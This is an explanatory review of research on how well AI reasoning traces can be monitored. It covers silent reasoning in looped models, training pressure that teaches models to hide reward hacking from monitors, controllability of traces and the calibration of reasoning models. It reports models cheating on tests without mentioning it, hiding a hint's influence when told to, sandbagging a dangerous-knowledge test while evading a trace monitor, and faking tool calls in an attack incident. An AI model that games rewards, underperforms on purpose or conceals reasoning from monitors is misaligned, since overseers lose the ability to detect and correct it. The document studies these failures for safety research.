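The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The figures of 40 and 6 minutes in the table come from a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which describes the people used for comparison as students who are good at mathematics competitions. An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly three years at one doubling a year and about two years even at Greenblatt's faster rate. One model's jump doesn't establish a new trend, but Taylor and colleagues at AISI report that some of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

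Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tasks. In the *Think Fast* collection, Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen, 24 minutes on competition mathematics and 2.6 hours on judging from an agent's actions whether it was sabotaging its task. A combined figure therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the researchers include. The mathematics result had a range of 17 to 41 minutes, so it is roughly consistent with AISI's.

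The estimates of how long people take matter as much. If people need half as long as the researchers assumed, every horizon halves. AISI's times are also estimates. A strong competitor works faster than a median one, so the same model would get a shorter horizon if researchers used the strong competitor's times.

In one variation, when researchers added a count from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, although the usage records showed no hidden reasoning tokens. The numbers contain no working and can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, so they presumably help by giving the model more places to compute in parallel. The added count made little difference on several other benchmarks.

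### What OpenAI has said about Astra's design

The argument over Astra began with its design. Just before the model's release in September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development.

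OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same post.

Everything more specific rests on press reports or inference. Kahn treats looping in Astra as a fact, and writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki's post, which Raschka quotes at length, gives the limit on depth but doesn't mention loops. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses loops, but notes that OpenAI could also have reached that depth by adding ordinary layers. In December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still called Astra only "reportedly"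 looped. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions a separate report, which OpenAI had also not confirmed, that the company deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its capabilities.

Pachocki's figure is more informative than a yes or no about loops, because the number of layer steps limits unwritten reasoning, and a block of 32 layers run twice allows as many steps as 64 separate layers. If the figure is right, Astra is still far from being able to work through long problems without a written trace.

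But a factor of two still matters. Measurements on open models suggest that the no-CoT horizon doubles with about every 30% increase in layers. On that basis, a model twice as deep would have a horizon about six times as long. The estimate is rough because the models also differed in other ways and repeated layers probably add less than new ones. Still, a company could stay within Pachocki's limit and make its model noticeably better at reasoning silently.

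The number of loops could also rise later. Huginn's developers varied it during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it, a fear also raised in the dispute over its release. There is some reason in the published research to doubt that loop counts will rise sharply. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model too little to justify the extra computation, and the stricter cost comparison, which covered models with up to 54 billion parameters, also used two loops.

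Astra's ability to reason without writing out its steps may come more from other causes. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". In November, OpenAI reported that reasoning without a written chain of thought improves with some architecture changes, but also as models get better at predicting text during pretraining.

### An experiment with the number of loops

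In 2025, Korbak and colleagues raised the possibility that such designs would reduce the need to write steps down. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether more loops make a model harder to monitor. They ran two small Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with the default four loops and then with six and eight. Nothing else about the models changed, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between Astra and its predecessors.

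The models answered questions from eight tasks. In five tasks, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor read each trace and flagged it if the model acknowledged relying on this information. Some prompts also included an instruction to hide the influence, or a warning that a monitor would be looking for it.

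The score allows for questions that the model could have answered anyway. Suppose it is right in three of four attempts with the guess and in one of four without it:

share of right answers due to the guess = (75% − 25%) ÷ 75% = 67%

If the monitor flags one of the three right answers, or 33%, the monitorability score is 33% ÷ 67% = 50%. The score cannot exceed 100%.

The table gives the smaller model's results when researchers told it directly to hide the influence of the guess. Scores fell on three of the eight tasks as the number of loops rose.

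| Task | Monitorability, 4 → 8 loops | Right answers, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Across all tasks, changes in monitorability were not significantly related to changes in accuracy or trace length.

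In one logic puzzle, the model's trace mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, 6 times with six loops and never with eight. With six loops, the model treated the guess as a check on its own work, and it still gave the same answer with eight.

The traces did not get shorter, so there is little sign that the models were doing less of their reasoning in the text. More probably, the extra loops made them better at following the instruction to conceal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about hiding an influence on request than about reasoning that is never written down. It also used very small models and only 50 logic questions.

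Wang and colleagues then compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always loops twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When instructed to conceal, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Looping alone evidently doesn't make a model unusually hard to monitor, although differences in training could hide a small effect.

### How much silent reasoning is too much

Shorter traces give a monitor less to inspect, whatever the reason they are short. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the drop in Astra's monitorability means that its traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

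Raschka is less worried, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less backtracking to write down. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet few people think Sol is dangerously opaque. This is a good reason not to treat every short trace as concealment, although a monitor still can't check reasoning that is missing from the trace.

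Current models still write out their reasoning on harder work. Astra fails most sudokus without a written trace, and a forty-minute horizon is short compared with a project that would take a person days. Silent steps are also hard to chain, because a conclusion from one pass can reach the bottom layers of the next only through the text, either openly or in a hidden code. According to 凤凰网, AISI also considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

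Researchers disagree about how much silent reasoning a model would need to escape oversight. Some think that even an hour's worth is too little to plan an escape past competent monitors. Others point to a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and faked tool calls. On this view, a model only has to silently find one trick that gives it somewhere unmonitored to think, and it can write out the rest of its plan there. OpenAI was apparently not monitoring those runs, so the incident doesn't show a model defeating a monitor. A policy researcher told Kahn that investigators later relied heavily on the models' traces to work out what had happened.

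Developers can keep more of the reasoning in writing by using a smaller model at higher reasoning effort. OpenAI found that such a model can match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, but it needs more computation for each answer.

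## How training changes what the written reasoning reveals

Even when a model has to write its reasoning down, training affects how much the text reveals. Reinforcement learning makes any text that led to a high reward more likely. A developer who changes the reward, the training data or the model's design can therefore change the written reasoning, often unintentionally.

### Penalising a suspicious trace

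Developers can penalise a model for writing "Let's hack" before it cheats on a test, but the model can often drop the words and keep cheating. Researchers use the term "optimisation pressure" for a reward or penalty that depends on the trace.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task that it can't solve but can pass by cheating on the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A program gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and a monitor subtracts 1 if the trace mentions cheating. The table uses invented numbers and the formula from DeepSeek's training recipe, which scores each attempt relative to the group of 16.

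| Attempts | What the model does | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Tries honestly and fails | −1.00 | −0.38 |
| 6 | Cheats and mentions it in the trace | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| 2 | Cheats without mentioning it | +1.00 | +2.65 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces open and silent cheating equally. The penalty lowers the score for open cheating to that of an honest failure, so training reinforces only silent cheating. If any attempts had solved the task honestly, training would have reinforced those too. A penalty is therefore most likely to backfire on tasks that the model can rarely solve without cheating.

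In 2025, Baker and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning trace can make the trace less revealing. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when the monitor found an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating, but its traces revealed the intention much less often. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists four other studies in which pressure from a monitor made traces less revealing.

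Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), has since reported figures from a small training run that exposed the model's traces to this kind of pressure. During the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

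If hacks increased in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without access to the traces, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant, so the pressure was probably the cause. The run with access was not part of any production model, and most of its hacks were still visible in the traces at the end.

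### Accidental grading

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. A developer can break such a rule by mistake, for instance by sending a grader the whole transcript instead of just the answer.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and two versions of GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make traces less informative, and is working on better internal checks.

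*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the outside group Redwood Research, largely accepts OpenAI's analysis. It says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Google's. Training with a grader that can see the traces pushes the model to change them only if something in a trace changes the score, and the effect should grow the more often this happens. The absence of a clear effect in these models is therefore only weak evidence that grading traces is safe in general.

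### Rewards that contradict the instructions

A reward can make reasoning traces misleading even if no grader sees them. Yan and Hewitt studied misspecified rewards, which favour something other than what the prompt asks for. Developers can't avoid such rewards entirely, because no automatic check captures exactly what they want from a complex task.

The researchers trained three open models on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a misspecified one.

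| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the misspecified reward favours | Hacks after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Scores for two responses that people liked equally | A higher score for Gemini's response than for Claude's | 93% to 100% |
| Programming | Code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests and fails others | 59% to 67% |

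Copies trained with the correct reward produced such answers at most 15% of the time. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the trace but not the answer, and flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the writing task, models produced up to three times the limit after traces that mostly discussed how to stay within it.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mainly reason about what is in their prompt. The prompt never mentioned the real target, so the models learned to hit it without learning to write about it. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

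These rewards are harsher than most real reward mistakes. Flawed tests usually accept correct programs as well as cheats, but here a correct program earned nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a misspecified reward can lead to written reasoning that reveals little, but it probably overstates how often this happens in practice. Some of these hacks would also be easy to catch by counting the words in the answer.

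Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They showed a language model a selection of attempts with their rewards and asked it to work out what was being rewarded. They then added the most useful description to the prompt during training. The models began to write about the real target, including the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method exposes the reward hacking but doesn't stop it, so the developer still has to correct the reward.

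### When training makes traces more informative

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then had not materially reduced monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that it can even make a model easier to monitor. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

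To measure monitorability, the researchers mostly planted hints in prompts and asked a monitor whether each hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flagged multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it did not flag, so a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages for the two models.

| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
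|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because Xiong and colleagues used the highest score in the first 300 steps, which is partly luck. They measured the later gains from that peak, which makes the later gains look smaller. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Problems that require a model to follow explicit instructions helped most, even when they came late. After 600 steps on other problems, another 600 steps on instruction-following problems brought the larger model to a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the version that never trained on them.

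Greater ability doesn't explain the gains in monitorability. Models kept getting better at their tasks, but the correlation between ability and monitorability was weak, and it was positive in some subjects and negative in others. Training the larger model on science made it harder to monitor on programming questions. Very hard training problems produced almost no gain in monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. This helps reconcile their result with Yan and Hewitt's. A model that pays more attention to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint in it, but that attention can't reveal an influence that came from the reward rather than the prompt.

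### Drift away from ordinary language

Training can also change the language of a reasoning trace. If a model rewarded only for its answers wrote "glorp" instead of "subtract" and still reached the correct answer of 369 jars, it would receive the same reward.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) permits unlimited drift of this kind, unlike supervised training, in which a model imitates example texts. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when models learned to solve kinds of problems that the original model could not be prompted to solve.

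Koller also proves that a developer can't limit drift without limiting the expected reward, and concludes that better monitorability may reduce performance in the most advanced models. The loss isn't necessarily large, however. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language reduced R1's performance only slightly.

GPT-6 Astra shows a mild form of drift. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and contains more phrases with unclear meaning. AISI could still generally understand the raw reasoning, but found preliminary evidence that it becomes less legible in later turns of long tasks.

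### Testing whether a model can control its trace

A model could also deliberately make its traces less revealing if it can control what they contain. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its trace. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when instructed may also have trouble leaving out a plan.

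OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lower-case letters or add a given word to every sentence.

controllability = traces that follow the instruction ÷ all traces

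The 13 reasoning models OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with more training. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model dropped by more than a factor of ten.

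Part of this apparent inability was habit. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026) that Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, even when that broke the instruction. When they blocked the model's two usual opening words, its average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4%. For a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, it rose from 2.9% to 22.5%. Compliance improved mainly on instructions to add text or change its style, and much less on instructions to leave information out. They also cite work in which a little further training increased control. Low scores on CoT-Control are therefore less reassuring than they first appeared.

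### The jump in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI's models no longer all scored low on CoT-Control. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

OpenAI compared traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the March scores, which combined traces of all lengths. Astra tends to write less than Sol, so the two models' traces in this range may come from different mixtures of questions. This difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. AISI's own test gave higher scores but the same ranking, with Astra following the instruction on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. Astra's control also weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

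In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra worked through a physics problem in alternating capital and lowercase letters and chose the right answer. In another, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked it to match an American official's nickname to a name. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Recalling a name takes no written reasoning, so the second example is less remarkable than it looks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

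Unlike in earlier models, control in Astra increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes to the model's design weren't responsible. The increase correlated with Astra's growing ability to answer without written reasoning. Other causes remain possible, including the pretraining data, whose composition OpenAI changed to improve Astra's behaviour.

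According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoT-Control than all current models, including Astra. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. Cheng adds that even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's. If that is right, control depends on how a company trains its models as well as on how capable they are, and the low scores from March did not represent the whole industry.

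### Following the causes through a model's development

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how each stage of development affects controllability and no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Both measures are easier to test than monitorability itself.

| What OpenAI studied | What it found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better have more no-CoT capability |
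| Architecture | Some changes increase no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase controllability |
| Training on text written by models | It can increase controllability |

The pretraining result uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average natural logarithm of the probability given to each actual token)

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and reducing perplexity is the main aim of pretraining.

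One plausible reason that lower perplexity brings more silent reasoning is that pretraining rewards models for working out answers internally. To predict what follows "17 × 24 − 39 =" in a textbook, for example, a model has to work out 369 before it writes anything. draganover collects further evidence that lower perplexity and silent reasoning are strongly correlated, and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures. Improving prediction is harder for a developer to give up than grading traces, because better prediction also makes models more capable.

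The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March result, in which more training made the Olmo model much less controllable. But that model was trained only on mathematics, where following an instruction about the reasoning trace brought no reward. Training on a wider range of tasks may teach a model to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning. This is a guess, though it would fit the increase in controllability during Astra's training.

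Training on text written by models could have a similar effect. If the text includes reasoning traces, a model may learn to treat reasoning like any other text, and models already follow instructions about ordinary text well. The text could also be a hidden source of pressure, because a developer who discards suspicious traces and trains a new model on the rest is selecting for harmless-looking reasoning, even if no grader sees a trace during reinforcement learning.

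OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability indicates what a model could leave out of its trace, but a model that can do a sum silently may still write it down. Controllability measures whether a model obeys a user's instruction, while the concern is a model that hides something for reasons of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in March that an ideal test would use models that naturally pursue harmful goals. Neither measure would detect the problem in Yan and Hewitt's models, whose traces were misleading even though nobody had told them to conceal anything.

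Astra nevertheless fits OpenAI's prediction of declining monitorability, since both measures rose while monitorability fell. However, OpenAI attributes most of the fall in ordinary use to shorter traces that leave out evidence, which suggests that silent reasoning contributed more than deliberate control.

Control made a bigger difference when researchers told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the traces caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes and less than 11% of Astra's.

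### Does controllability predict monitorability?

A model's overall controllability score is a poor predictor of how easy the model is to monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues compared the two in 12 models and divided the control tasks into three groups. In suppression tasks, the model must leave something out, such as a given word. In addition tasks, it must put something in, such as a number before each sentence. In style tasks, it must change the form, for example by writing in Spanish or in capitals.

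Models that were good at suppression were harder to monitor on some tests, while those good at addition and style were mostly easier to monitor. A combined score mixes these opposite tendencies, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what their traces reveal.

The groups also seem to involve different abilities. The table shows rank correlations between tasks across the 12 models, from 1 (the same ranking on both tasks) to −1 (the reverse ranking).

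| Tasks compared | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and style tasks with one another | 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.88 |
| The two suppression tasks with each other | 0.74 | One pair |
| Suppression tasks with addition and style tasks | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.05 |

With only 12 models, a single correlation must be stronger than about 0.59 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The average correlation of −0.29 is therefore weak evidence that suppression and the other skills work against each other. There is better evidence that they are separate, because blocking the usual opening words also affected the suppression tasks differently.

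Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Haskins and others, who trained models on documents about monitoring and found that more controllable models were more likely to obscure their reasoning afterwards. The ability to start each sentence with a given phrase predicted this, but the ability to change the case of letters did not. Starting sentences with a phrase is an addition task, so a skill that accompanies good monitorability in ordinary models may still help a model conceal things when such training gives it a reason to.

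Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting suppression separately from the other two groups. They also want models tested for a more worrying ability, adding false information that misleads a monitor. A rise like Astra's is still a good reason to test directly whether a model can evade monitoring.

### Rewarding informative traces

Developers might be able to reverse some of the damage by rewarding traces for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that does this without a monitor. It rewards a trace for the information it gives about the model's own output. In a simplified form, for a single output:

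information in bits = log₂(probability of the output given the prompt and the trace ÷ probability given the prompt alone)

If the prompt alone makes an output 25% likely and the trace raises this to 50%, the trace provides one bit of information about the output. A trace that discusses a word limit would probably score badly if the answer were three times too long, because the trace would make that answer harder to predict.

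Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three kinds of models with damaged traces: models that had learned to compress their reasoning, models trained against a monitor, and models trained on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict in models without such damage.

This method still puts optimisation pressure on traces, but it doesn't favour text that looks harmless, so it is less likely to teach a model to hide misbehaviour. However, a trace can predict an answer without explaining it. For example, a model might choose option D because the prompt included a professor's opinion, then argue for D without mentioning that opinion. The method should therefore help more with traces that have become too short or misleading about the output than with traces that omit the reason for a choice.

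## Convincing reasoning for wrong answers

A reasoning trace can reveal a lot about a model's output and still contain an argument for a wrong answer. The model may be overconfident, giving its answers more confidence than their accuracy warrants. Readers may also be overconfident and accept answers they have no good reason to believe. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model may give a wrong answer only 55% confidence and still persuade a reader with a page of fluent algebra. A reader who redoes the calculation will catch the error however confident the model was.

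### Measuring a model's confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To measure it, researchers usually ask a model for a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. They group the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

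Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |70% − 90%| = 20 points. If the model gives 60% confidence to another 100 answers and gets 60 right, the second bin has no gap, and the ECE for all 200 answers is 10 points.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also calculate AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

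The Brier score reflects both properties:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If it had stated 70% confidence, it would have scored 0.21, the best possible score when every answer gets the same confidence. A model therefore can't expect to improve its score by misstating its confidence.

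### Does reasoning improve calibration?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. The study compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four bases, each with 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on all three measures in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model had an ECE of 12.9 points, compared with 4.2 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, although their accuracy was almost the same.

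Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement in calibration to behaviors such as considering alternatives and backtracking. The models' confidence became more accurate as their traces went on, and calibration got worse when the researchers removed these behaviors from the traces.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned, and reached a less favourable conclusion. On difficult science questions, more reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, it hardly raised accuracy and made calibration worse.

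They also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level. Because all the answers are wrong, expected calibration error (ECE) equals average confidence, so a rise means that the model has become more confident in its wrong answers. Between low and high effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. A model that has learned to reconsider its answers may be better calibrated than one that hasn't, and may still become too confident when it reasons for longer about something it doesn't know.

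Differences in accuracy also distort the comparison. If two models give every answer 95% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 25 points for one that is right 70% of the time, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with and without reasoning, then adjusted for accuracy. In some tests of stated confidence, the adjustment changed which version looked better calibrated in 50% to 60% of comparisons. Much of the apparent calibration gain on hard benchmarks may therefore be a gain in accuracy. This problem affects the TriviaQA result less because the two models were about equally accurate.

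Results on newer models are also mixed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two models how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it step by step, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The table gives the ECE in points.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before → after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 19.5 → 19.4 | 7.1 → 7.7 |
| Mathematics | 38.1 → 31.5 | 18.8 → 10.8 |
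| Logic puzzles | 48.3 → 28.6 | 34.1 → 47.2 |

Working through the problem made almost no difference on general knowledge and helped both models in mathematics. On logic puzzles, it helped GPT-5.4 but made Claude's calibration much worse.

A little reasoning may improve a model's Brier score as much as a lot does. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement may again come from better accuracy.

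Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on 41 questions about an invented financial archive, asking each question three times. When the models received only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were graded correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in the same confidence range. The grader rejected some right answers over wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

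Models can also express confidence as a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the ranges models gave with 95% confidence contained the true value at most 44% of the time, and more reasoning had no consistent effect. More effort did help Claude Opus 5.5 in the earlier experiment on thermal properties, but there the agent could test its ideas in a simulator, whereas the models in this study had to estimate quantities such as health statistics. Reasoning seems to improve calibration when it can uncover a mistake, but much less when the model lacks a fact.

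### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer, which researchers call abstaining. For example, if a shop receives 17 crates of jars and 39 jars are broken, nobody can work out how many are whole without knowing how many jars each crate held.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed, and on questions that had false premises or no known answer. All seven were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones. The ordinary versions of these models were, on average, better at abstaining than at solving.

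The reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their traces, but continued instead of abstaining. All seven models abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison group. That comparison favours the people, who only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to abstain in their own words. But the researchers had warned the models that information might be missing.

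Larger models can do well when the format lets them express doubt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions that a model had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models tended to give about 25% confidence, which is chance with four options. They were underconfident, since they were right more often than that, perhaps because the options contained clues.

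Even leading models may guess when the format doesn't encourage them to express doubt. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that three frontier models answered nearly all unanswerable questions about images under ordinary instructions. A very strong instruction to abstain raised one abstention score from 1% to 41%, so the models had apparently detected some of the problems but answered anyway. The effect of reasoning also varies between models. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that reasoning improved abstention on unanswerable questions about videos by 4 to 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but worsened it for Qwen3-VL.

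### How a trace builds support for a mistake

Suppose a model starts the original jar problem by writing that 17 × 24 is 418, when it is 408. It subtracts 39 to get 379, then checks the result by adding 39 back, which gives 418. The check succeeds, but it tests only the subtraction. Every later line is consistent with the mistake, and those lines are all part of the model's input when it generates its confidence estimate.

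*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes "hypothesis lock-in", in which an early idea makes text that agrees with it more likely, and that agreement raises the model's confidence without making the idea any more likely to be right. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiment doesn't confirm it. The experiment used only 47 trick questions, and the small model tested had its lowest calibration error with the longest reasoning. Models can also recover from early mistakes by backtracking, though early mistakes do seem to matter more than later ones. According to Amii, when researchers inserted errors into reasoning traces, those near the beginning did the most damage.

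*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) offers indirect evidence from models that handle images. A model's confidence can be estimated from the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Reasoning made this estimate less accurate in most tests, and in one case the calibration error rose from 4.7 to 20 points. This is probably because once a trace contains a conclusion, the model is almost certain to repeat it, even if it is wrong.

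Another way to estimate the model's confidence is to run it several times and count how often it reaches the same answer. Reasoning improved the calibration of this estimate in all 16 comparisons. Separate runs can make different early mistakes, so agreement between them is better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement within one trace.

### Why training can reward guessing

Training that rewards only right answers reinforces lucky guesses and never reinforces abstaining. In the DeepSeek recipe, for example, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets the same low score as a wrong guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) credits Kalai and colleagues with pointing out this incentive to guess.

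A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

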